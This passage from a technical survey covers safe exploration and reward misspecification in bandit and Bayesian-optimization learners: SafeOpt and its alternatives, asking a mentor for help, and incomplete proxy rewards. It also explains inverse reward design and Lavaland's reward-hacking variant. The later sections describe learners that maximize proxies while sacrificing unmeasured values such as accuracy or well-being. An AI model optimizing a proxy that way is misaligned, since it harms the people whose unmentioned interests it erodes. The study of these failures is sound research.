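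The theorem places two conditions on the kernel. Its eigenfunctions, the independent patterns that combine to form reward functions, must stay bounded when the learner restricts the kernel to a small cube. Their weights, the eigenvalues, must shrink fast enough as the cube gets smaller. Matérn kernels satisfy both conditions. A general linear model does not always satisfy them, because the needle construction has no neighbourhoods within which to contain an error. The algorithm also requires ε and a bound on the norm of the approximating function as inputs.

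Maran and Szepesvári also study data already collected by sampling actions from a fixed distribution. The relevant quantity is the Lebesgue constant, the largest factor by which kernel regression can magnify a bounded error in the reward function. If the eigenfunctions are bounded by 1, this constant is at most √d_eff, where d_eff is roughly the number of eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues exceed the ridge parameter τ. It is only of order log(1/τ) for periodic kernels in one dimension whose eigenvalues never increase with frequency, and of order (log(1/τ))^(2m−1) for products of such kernels in m dimensions.

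These improvements are asymptotic and can be small or absent in practice. With τ = 10⁻⁶ and constants ignored, a periodic Matérn kernel in one dimension has √d_eff of about 32 for ν = 1/2 but only about 3 for ν = 5/2, while the logarithm is about 14. In five dimensions, the ninth power of the logarithm is about 18 billion.

Ordinary Matérn and squared exponential kernels on a bounded interval don't automatically meet the condition on eigenfunctions, but a designer can make them periodic with little change by choosing a long period. Maran and Szepesvári construct a kernel with irregular eigenvalues for which the Lebesgue constant grows like √d_eff, so the penalty is unavoidable for some kernels. Two kernels with similar effective dimensions can therefore differ greatly in how far a small error spreads to untried actions.

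### Unknown smoothness

A designer may be confident that rewards vary smoothly without knowing how smoothly. Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, considers actions between 0 and 1 and measures smoothness around a best action a*:

μ* − μ(a) ≤ L·|a* − a|^α.

An exponent α of 2 describes a rounded peak, 1 allows a pointed one, and 1/2 allows a sharp spike. If the learner knows α and L, its best possible worst-case regret grows like T^((α+1)/(2α+1)).

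Guessing α is risky because, according to Hadiji, earlier algorithms may have no guarantee if they overestimate the smoothness. If they underestimate it, they get only the weaker guarantee for rougher functions. Gur, Momeni and Wager (2021) find the same asymmetry in *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits*, where smoothness describes how rewards vary with context. For a standard algorithm, overestimating smoothness makes worst-case regret proportional to T, while underestimating it still gives sublinear regret, but only at the rate for rougher functions.

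Locatelli and Carpentier proved in 2018 that an algorithm that must discover the smoothness cannot, in general, do as well as one that knows it from the start, because keeping regret low on smooth functions leaves too few trials to detect a narrow peak.

1. Suppose the learner's regret is at most B on every smooth function in some class. Take one in which a wide range of actions is worse than the best by Δ. The learner can make at most B/Δ trials in that range.
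2. A rougher function may look the same except for a narrow peak in that range, which rises above the old best action by Δ. Its width is about Δ^(1/α), where α is the exponent of the rougher class, so there are about Δ^(−1/α) places where it could be.
3. At least one of these places gets no more than (B/Δ)·Δ^(1/α) trials, but detecting the peak takes about 1/Δ² trials. The learner can therefore miss it whenever B is below about Δ^(−(α+1)/α).
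4. The largest such Δ is about B^(−α/(α+1)). A learner that misses the peak loses this much per round, or T·B^(−α/(α+1)) in total.

This loss grows as B shrinks. Hadiji shows that the best achievable compromises form a family, with one for each m between 1/2 and 1. For a given m, an algorithm can have regret of order T^θ for every α at once, up to logarithms, where θ = max(m, 1 − mα/(α+1)). No algorithm can improve on this exponent at one α without doing worse at another. The table gives T^θ for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

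| Learner | α = 1/2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows α | 31,600 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Adaptive, m = 1/2 | 100,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 |
| Adaptive, m = 3/5 | 63,100 | 15,800 | 4,000 |
| Adaptive, m = 2/3 | 46,400 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Each adaptive learner with m above 1/2 matches the known-smoothness rate at exactly one exponent α. The designer no longer has to state α, but still decides which kind of reward function to favour by choosing m. Setting m to 3/5 favours rounded peaks but gives higher regret if the best action is on a sharp spike.

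Hadiji's algorithm, MeDZO, achieves these rates by starting with a fine grid and making it coarser over time. Each phase lasts twice as long as the previous one and uses half as many cells. To avoid losing what it has found, the learner can also choose to repeat a random action from an earlier phase. The proven constants are so large that, with m = 1/2 and α = L = 1, the bound is smaller than T only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds. The table therefore shows rates but doesn't predict actual regret.

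The loss from adapting comes from having to collect rewards while learning. Hadiji notes that if only the final choice of action counts, a learner can adapt to unknown smoothness and lose only logarithmic factors. Similarly, Zhu proves that the overhead of selecting among models of different complexity is logarithmic in supervised learning but polynomial for regret.

### Adapting by assuming self-similarity

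With a further assumption, called self-similarity, an algorithm can adapt to unknown smoothness without this penalty. The assumption requires the reward functions to be about as rough at small scales as at large ones. Gur and colleagues define it by dividing the contexts into cells of width h and fitting a polynomial to each reward function in each cell. Smoothness of order β means that the error of the fit is at most a constant times h^β. Self-similarity also requires the error to be at least another constant times h^β somewhere, for every small enough h.

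With both bounds, the learner can infer β by comparing errors at different scales. If halving the cells' width reduces the largest error from 0.04 to 0.02, β is about 1, and if the error falls to 0.01, β is about 2. In practice, the learner also has to separate this error from noise. Gur and colleagues use this kind of procedure to match, up to logarithmic factors, the best rate possible when the smoothness is known.

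Self-similarity excludes functions that look smooth at every scale the learner has examined but have a narrow peak or dip at a finer one. The response to a drug that is harmless at most doses but toxic within a narrow range could be such a function. The assumption looks weak in the regret theorems because it doesn't lower the best possible worst-case regret when β is known. No finite set of trials can confirm the condition at scales finer than the gaps between them. The condition can also fail for very simple functions. If all the reward functions are constant, polynomials fit them perfectly and there is no error from which to infer β.

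*Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (Ma and Cai, 2025) extends these results to rewards that depend on the context through a single weighted sum of its features. A learner with the optimal rate for β = 2 can have regret on functions with β = 1 that exceeds the optimal rate for those functions by a factor of order T^(4/15), about 40 for a million rounds. Assuming self-similarity makes adaptation possible again, but the designer must still give a range for β, and the theorem doesn't cover every range. If the lower end is 0.9, the upper end must be above 4, so the theorem doesn't cover the range from 0.9 to 1.9 used in the paper's simulations.

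### Changing the benchmark

A designer who doesn't trust any assumption about how actions are related can compare the learner with a weaker benchmark. Smooth regret, which Zhu uses for unstructured problems, defines such a benchmark using a reference distribution over actions and a fraction h. The learner competes with the best probability distribution that gives no set of actions more than 1/h times its reference probability. In effect, the benchmark is the average reward of the best fraction h of actions under the reference distribution.

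This makes learning possible without structure because the learner can work with a random sample of actions. It draws (1/h)·log T actions from the reference distribution, treats them as an ordinary bandit problem, and ignores all others. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the sample contains at least one action from the best fraction h, and on average such an action is as good as the benchmark. With h = 1% and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the sample has K ≈ 1,400 actions and √(KT) is about 37,000, whether the full set has a million actions or infinitely many.

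The learner needs no assumption that similar actions have similar rewards, but the designer has to choose the reference distribution, which determines which missed opportunities count as regret. Suppose a drug can be given at any dose from 0.1 to 100 milligrams, and the reward is 1 between 1 and 2 milligrams and 0 elsewhere. Let h be 5%. If the reference distribution is uniform in milligrams, the effective range has a probability of 1%, so the benchmark is 0.2. If it is uniform on a logarithmic scale, the effective range has a probability of 10%, so the benchmark is 1. A learner that helps one patient in five has no regret against the first benchmark, but its regret against the second is 0.8 per patient.

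A designer can also exclude actions by giving them a reference probability of zero. This may be sensible for treatments known to be dangerous. But if an excluded action is the only effective treatment, the learner can have zero smooth regret without curing anyone.

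## Safety guarantees for untried actions: proofs and simulations

Regret adds up losses over all rounds, so a learner can satisfy every bound described so far and still give a few patients a dangerous dose. Safe exploration is stricter and requires every action the learner tries to have an average reward of at least some threshold h. This must hold even the first time the learner tries an action, so any guarantee depends on a structural assumption.

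### How SafeOpt enlarges its safe set

SafeOpt is the best-known algorithm for this problem. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Sui and colleagues (2015) and reports that researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. The designer supplies a Gaussian process model, a Lipschitz constant L and a starting set of actions known to be safe. In each round, the learner takes four steps.

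1. It computes an interval μ(a) ± β·s(a) for the reward of every action and keeps only the part that overlaps with that action's earlier intervals.
2. It adds an action a' to the safe set if, for some action a already in the set, the lower end of a's interval minus L·dist(a, a') is at least h.
3. It picks out two kinds of safe action. A maximizer could still be the best safe action, because the upper end of its interval is at least as high as every safe action's lower end. An expander could enlarge the safe set, because its upper end minus L·dist(a, a') is at least h for some a' outside the set.
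4. It tries the maximizer or expander with the widest interval.

SafeOpt is thus pessimistic about which actions are safe but optimistic about which trials might enlarge the safe set.

Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2, and the interval of a tried action has a lower end of 1. The reward can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the learner certifies every action within 0.5 of the tried action. If the upper end is 1.4, the tried action is an expander as long as some action lies between 0.5 and 0.7 away. If the learner next tries an action at distance 0.5 and finds a lower end of 0.8 there, the safe set extends to 0.9 from the first action. By repeating this, the learner can get far from where it started.

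If the true L is 4, the reward at distance 0.5 could be as low as −1, and any certified action beyond distance 0.25 may be unsafe. Those actions make up half of the ones certified around the first action in one dimension, and 97% by volume in five dimensions. No one could detect this risk from data on the first action alone.

Assuming too large an L limits exploration but doesn't compromise safety. If the assumed L is 4 and the true L is 2, the learner certifies actions only up to distance 0.25. On a grid of actions 0.3 apart, it would certify nothing new unless further trials raised the lower end to 1.2.

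When all its assumptions hold, SafeOpt finds, with high probability, the best action it can reach safely, which may not be the best action overall. If a range of harmful doses separates the starting dose from a better one, the learner never reaches the better dose.

### Simulations with a common shortcut

The safety proof requires intervals that contain every action's true reward in every round. In the theorems that Fiedler and colleagues review, β must be at least the reward function's RKHS norm, B, plus a term for noise. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt had instead set β heuristically, usually to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, so the proof does not apply. They ran two simulations to see whether a β of 2 causes trouble in practice.

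The first simulation tested only the intervals. Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with norm 10 on the range from −2 to 2, using a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy observations and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set. On average, the function left the two-standard-deviation band at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

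The standard deviation of this count was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 possible for that average, so for most functions the band must have failed on nearly all data sets or on hardly any. Someone with a single unknown function can't tell which kind it is. But all the observations lay between 0 and 1, while the check covered the whole range, so many failures may have been far from any data. SafeOpt rarely relies on the band far from the data, because it expands step by step.

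The second simulation therefore ran SafeOpt itself on one function of the same type. The threshold was slightly below the function's average value, and the Lipschitz constant was 10% above the function's steepest slope, so only errors in the intervals could lead to an unsafe choice. SafeOpt chose an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs from random safe starting points.

This function was unusually difficult. The rate equals the worst among the 100 functions in a broader comparison, where the average was about 4%. The table shows the results of that comparison. Final performance scores the learner's final choice from 0% (the threshold) to 100% (the highest reward).

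| SafeOpt setting (true norm 10) | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Valid formula, B = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Fiedler and colleagues set the formula to allow unsafe choices in at most 1% of runs. With a norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average rate over functions still met this target, but the rate for the worst function was 13 times too high. The theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, so a test that averages over many functions can miss a serious failure. The correct bound prevented unsafe choices, but in 30% of runs the learner never started exploring. When the bound was twice the true norm,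 this happened in 68% of runs.

The kernel can also be wrong. With a length scale four times too long, the learner again made unsafe choices even though it had the norm that was correct for the original kernel. (Fiedler and colleagues report a rate of 12.57% over all runs but 9.43% for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average cannot exceed its maximum.)

### Why the norm is hard to know

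Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two actions, the norm can be written as an integral over frequencies that penalises rapid oscillation. This integral gives a good intuition for what a large norm means, but it doesn't provide a number for a function nobody has measured. Other formulas use the function's exact values at finitely many points, but in general they give only lower bounds, and safety requires an upper bound.

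An engineer may know how much a patient's comfort changes per volt of stimulation, but the norm also depends on the kernel's length scale, as in the earlier example with two actions. Choosing a very large B to be careful may leave the learner stuck, and without a sense of typical values, the designer can't judge what counts as large.

A Lipschitz constant is easier to interpret because it limits how fast the reward changes. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. Estimating it from trials is circular when every trial has to be safe, because the learner needs the constant to know which trials it may make.

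Safe trials also reveal slopes only in the safe region, and rewards may fall much faster at its edge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a state of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if a is 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. Trials with only values of a below 1 would give little reason to expect this growth.

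### Methods that replace the norm bound

Fiedler and colleagues' solution, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), no longer uses the Gaussian process to judge safety. If a trial gives an observed reward y and the noise never exceeds E, the true reward is at least y − E, so all actions within distance (y − E − h)/L of the tried action are safe. With y = 1.1, E = 0.1, h = 0 and L = 2, this distance is again 0.5. The guarantee holds with certainty rather than with high probability. The Gaussian process still helps to choose among safe actions, so its errors can make the search less efficient but not unsafe.

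In the comparison above, LoSBO made no unsafe choices, failed to start exploring in 0.018% of runs, and had a final performance of 90.9%. The theorem guaranteed that no choice would be unsafe, because Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the test functions. The simulation is therefore evidence that LoSBO explores well, but not that engineers can supply a correct L. The method also needs a safe starting set and a strict limit on the noise, which rules out normally distributed noise. There is no proof that LoSBO finds the best action it could safely reach.

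SafeOpt and LoSBO also need a finite list of actions to find the expanders and maximizers, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical above three dimensions. With 100 values per dimension, the list has a million actions in three dimensions and ten billion in five. Fiedler and colleagues' variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the list by searching directly for the highest optimistic score within the safe set, which is a union of balls around tried actions. Its safety depends on the same assumptions as LoSBO's.

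*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm bound but estimates it from data. The norm of the Gaussian process's prediction tends to be too low, so the method trains a neural network to predict the true norm. It then generates many random functions that fit the observed data and vary freely elsewhere, and requires the estimate to be at least their average norm plus a margin for sampling error. For a toy function with norm 1, this minimum was 5.71 after five trials and 1.71 after 50.

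The theorem behind PACSBO assumes that the true norm is no larger than the long-run average norm of the random functions. The designer influences that average by limiting the size of the functions' coefficients, and so has to guess a limit on the coefficients instead of guessing B. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, the trials are few and the limit is too small. They prove a bound on the estimated norm, but leave a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

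Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 algorithm has such a proof. It sets B near the top of the random functions' norms instead of near their average. With the settings in their experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the probability of making only safe choices is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. In a test on 200 functions, the estimated norm was too low for only two. The algorithm also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

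This proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody has access to the distribution that real reward functions come from, so the assumption amounts to a prior. Like the random functions, the 200 test functions were weighted sums of curves from a single kernel, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of reward functions.

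Another approach makes no assumption about the shape of the function, but accepts some unsafe trials. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) represents safety with a separate function, whose value the learner observes after each trial. Its algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, uses online conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of intervals according to past errors. The algorithm keeps a score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one, and a higher score means a larger β. Once the score reaches 1, β is infinite and the learner chooses only from its starting set until the score drops.

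Suppose a designer allows 10 unsafe trials in 100, the score starts at 0, and the update rate is 1. Each unsafe trial then adds about 0.92 to the score, and each safe one subtracts about 0.08. If the first trial is unsafe, β rises from 0 to about 1.75. If the second is also unsafe, the learner returns to its starting set for 11 trials. When safety feedback has no noise, the method guarantees that the share of unsafe trials stays within the target for any safety function, even one with sudden jumps. A second version handles noisy feedback and meets the target with a probability the designer chooses.

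The target cannot be zero, so the designer has to decide how many unsafe trials are acceptable. The count also treats all unsafe trials alike, so in a drug trial, mild nausea and a death would each use up one of the ten. SAFE-BOCP requires feedback on whether each trial was safe before the next one begins, which is impossible for side effects that take years to appear. Like the other methods, it also needs a starting set that is actually safe.

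### Asking a mentor for help

A learner doesn't need a starting set if it can ask someone who knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that faces a new situation x in each round, such as a new patient, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, in that round. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The learner never observes payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

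Earlier work often used Bayesian inference to decide when to ask, which is hard to compute in complex environments. Plaut and colleagues instead assume local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x'))| ≤ L·dist(x, x').

In other words, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. If the mentor always chooses the best action, this follows from the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

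Local generalization alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, so the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Their proof uses two actions, with situations spread evenly between 0 and 1.

1. Divide the range into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe. The other has a risk that rises from 0 at the edges to L/(2f) in the middle.
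2. The safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalization, because both actions are safe at the edges. An answer in one section therefore reveals nothing about the others.
3. If there are many more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them and is wrong about half the time. If there are also many fewer sections than rounds, the small risks add up to near certainty.

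Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. No choice has a risk of catastrophe above 1 in 20,000. But a learner that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

The learner can succeed if it also knows a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues require this class to have a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure of richness. If only the VC dimension is finite, situations must also not concentrate too heavily in any one region. The algorithm weights each candidate policy and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever a policy proposes an action that the mentor has not shown in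 any sufficiently similar situation. The weights limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's choice, and the similarity check limits the risk of each departure.

If a situation is described by n numbers, total regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), leaving out logarithms and other factors. Total regret can shrink as T grows because the learner knows T in advance and is more cautious when T is larger. For a million rounds and n = 1, these expressions are 0.01 and 100,000. For n = 10, they are 0.52 and 720,000, so the learner would ask in most rounds and the guarantee would still be weak. The algorithm does not need to know L, but the regret bound is proportional to L, so a hospital that doesn't know L can't calculate how safe the learner is.

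### Irreversible environments

In the 2024 model, the learner only tries to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to Markov decision processes, in which the learner also seeks reward. In one example, the learner faces two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, it can't tell them apart until it has made an irreversible choice.

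Most regret theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any error, for example because it starts afresh in each episode. Others compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, a self-driving car accumulates no further regret after it crashes. Plaut and colleagues assume no resets and compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor earns when run separately from the same starting state.

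Local generalization now means that copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes the probabilities of the next states by at most L times the distance between the two states. A small departure from the mentor's path can reduce reward in all the remaining rounds. Plaut and colleagues show that regret is therefore at most T + 1 times the regret bound in the catastrophe model. For a new version of their algorithm, that bound is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so regret in the decision process grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of questions grows at the same rate.

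As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first theorem to show that average regret vanishes in such environments with infinitely many states. The rate is slow, though. For a million rounds, the expression is about 31,600 when n = 1 and 534,000 when n = 10, again without constants and logarithms. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a heavy computation over the class of policies.

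The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization could fail for a description that used size alone. They reply that a more careful description would treat the two spots as dissimilar, but it could do so only if it already reflected where the risk changes. The learner does not need the description itself, but it does need exact distances to earlier cases. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains an open problem.

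Both algorithms take an action only if the mentor chooses it now or has taken it in a similar situation. If the mentor never prescribes a treatment, the learner never tries it, whether the treatment is lethal or better than everything the mentor uses. Missing the better treatment does not increase regret, because regret is measured against the mentor.

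## Models and simulations of features left out of the reward

A safety threshold on the reward protects only what the reward measures. If a news site rewards only clicks, its learner can stay above the threshold by showing a page of false headlines. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied how bad the result can get when a learner optimizes such an incomplete reward for as long as it can.

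### The incomplete-reward theorem

In their model, the world's state consists of L attributes that people value, and true utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if its cost C(s), which also rises with every attribute, is at most 0. Each attribute has a minimum value. The learner receives a proxy reward function that rises with J of the attributes (J < L) and ignores the others. It changes the state gradually and in the long run raises the proxy as high as possible.

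Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, which could be a news site's clicks x and accuracy y. True utility is x + y, and feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the one before. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. Suppose the site starts at x = y = 3, with a utility of 6, and the proxy is x alone. The table shows the most clicks the learner can get at each level of accuracy.

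| Accuracy y | Clicks x | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Utility rises at first because the site has unused budget. After that, the learner can increase clicks only by cutting accuracy. Giving up the first unit of accuracy adds 0.42 units of clicks, while giving up the last ten units adds only 0.07 in total. The learner makes even this last exchange because its reward doesn't include accuracy. If the minimum accuracy were −100, utility would end at about −96.

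Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy has this effect if, for every utility level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact set. A compact set is bounded and includes its edges.

1. Choose any utility level u. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value in the set.
2. Starting from that state, lower an unmentioned attribute. The proxy stays the same, but this frees resources that can raise a mentioned attribute. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u.
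3. A learner that keeps raising the proxy eventually passes the highest value in the set, and from then on utility is below u.

Step 2 works only if the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The theorem therefore states that utility can end below any chosen level if some unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum.

The condition fails when exchanges are always worthwhile. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y becomes worth twice as much, so optimizing the proxy does no harm.

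Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes the proxy included, utility eventually fell below its starting level. But this example does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. If the proxy is the sum of two attributes, utility ends at about 14.1, out of a possible 20, however low the attributes are allowed to go.

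### When the loss is real

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the theorem describes what would happen if the minimums were low, and they may not be. For example, if the news site starts at x = y = 2 and accuracy cannot fall below 0, utility rises from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is such a limit.

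Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned attribute is now above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. This holds at x = y = 3, because no state with zero accuracy has a utility above 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already proved that if optimization settles on a single state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. Together, the condition and the proof imply that the site ends up worse off than it began. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but designers can try to assess whether it holds by asking if any number of clicks would make up for having no accuracy at all.

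### Fixing the reward or updating it

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper lets the reward refer to the full state, so that the learner must leave unmentioned attributes unchanged. Any gain in the proxy then increases utility. If accuracy stays at 3, the site stops at 6.58, close to the best possible value. However, the learner has to avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the learner might destroy a lot of accuracy for a tiny gain in clicks before anyone can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient learner, which lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as gains in the proxy require. At each update, the designer picks the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resources, for the proxy. Utility then rises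 as long as the state changes little between updates. For instance, at x = 2 and y = 4, a small amount of resources adds four times as much utility when used for clicks as when used for accuracy. A designer who rewards clicks until the two sensitivities are equal, and then stops, reaches the best state.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best state for any number of attributes, provided that U is concave and C is convex. In each round, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the learner holds all others fixed. Neth objects that measuring sensitivities requires measuring every attribute and true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do this. A less demanding policy is to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse, but harm may appear late or have other causes.

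### Treating the reward as evidence

In the incomplete-reward model, the learner takes the designer's reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it instead as evidence of what the designer wants, and only for the environment the designer had in mind. Their robot moves across a grid, and the reward of a route is a weighted sum of its features, as in a linear bandit. If the true weights are w*, the probability that the designer writes down the weights w̃ is proportional to

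exp(β·w*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ lists the average feature totals of the routes the robot takes in the training environment when it follows w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. From this and a prior, the robot computes a posterior distribution over w* by Bayes' rule. (The exact calculation would require planning routes for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.)

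If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is 0 whatever weights the designer writes. The designer's choice therefore provides no evidence about the true lava weight, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior, even if the designer wrote a weight of 0.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose a shortcut through lava earns 0.4 more reward than a detour, before counting the lava, and the robot considers lava weights of −1, 0 and 1 equally likely. A robot that maximises average reward uses the mean weight, 0, and takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead samples weights from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst case. With a weight of −1, the shortcut is 0.6 worse than the detour, so the robot goes around.

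This pessimism depends on a reference point. Adding a constant to every route's features doesn't change which route has the highest average reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. If one of two actions has all its features set to 0, the robot chooses that action unless the other is better under every sampled weight. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is if the zero point is the starting state, and tries to reproduce what it did in training if the zero point is the average features from training. The training average worked best in a preliminary comparison, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

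### Lavaland

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava. There were four variants.

| Variant | What the reward uses | How lava can mislead the robot |
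|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | The lava weight had no effect in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training | One sensor reads lava as target, the other as grass |
| Raw observations | A linear fit to 50 numbers per cell | The fit gives lava an arbitrary reward |
| Classifier | A classifier for dirt, grass and target | The classifier may label lava as target |

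In the first two variants, the robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The results for raw observations were similar, even though the designer had no indicator for lava. All methods did worse with the classifier. The literal robot had a good chance of meeting at least one lava cell labelled as target, and the robot using inverse reward design had to infer its uncertainty from labels that left out much of the difference between lava and other terrain.

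The experiment shows that the robot can often recognise when its reward is unreliable. Because the only unfamiliar terrain was harmful, and a robot that never moved would also have had a perfect score, the experiment doesn't show that avoiding unfamiliar terrain is a good policy.

### Indifference or ignorance

A reward that leaves out a feature can mean that the designer doesn't care about it or that the designer never considered it. The literal robot always treats the omission as indifference. Inverse reward design treats it as ignorance if the feature was absent in training, which is reasonable for lava. But if accuracy varied among the training articles and the designer still rewarded only clicks, the method treats this as evidence that accuracy matters little, even though the designer may have left it out because it was hard to measure. The robot can allow for this only if its model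 of the designer includes the fact that the designer had no way to reward accuracy. Inverse reward design therefore does not solve the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where designers leave out attributes they know to be valuable.

Assuming ignorance also means missing some benefits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Suppose crossing an unfamiliar terrain adds 0.4 to the reward, but lava subtracts 10. If fewer than 4% of unfamiliar terrains are lava, a robot that crosses all of them does better on average than one that avoids them. Caution rules out more actions when actions have many parts. If 5% of parts have an unfamiliar property, only about 8% of actions with 50 randomly chosen parts contain no such part.

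The robot can reduce this drawback by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) collects new environments in batches and asks a person which of several reward functions leads to the best behaviour in each. The robot plans cautiously while it learns from the answers. Liampas reports that the method adapted quickly to new features on 12 × 12 grids. It still relies on a person who can distinguish harmful features, such as lava, from valuable ones, such as gold.

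### Mentioned but underweighted

A reward that includes every attribute people value can still fail if it weights them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off differently than people do. They prove that when the feasible states are bounded, optimizing such a proxy can lead to any state where no attribute can rise without another falling, including the worst such state. In their example, a restaurant's learner is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

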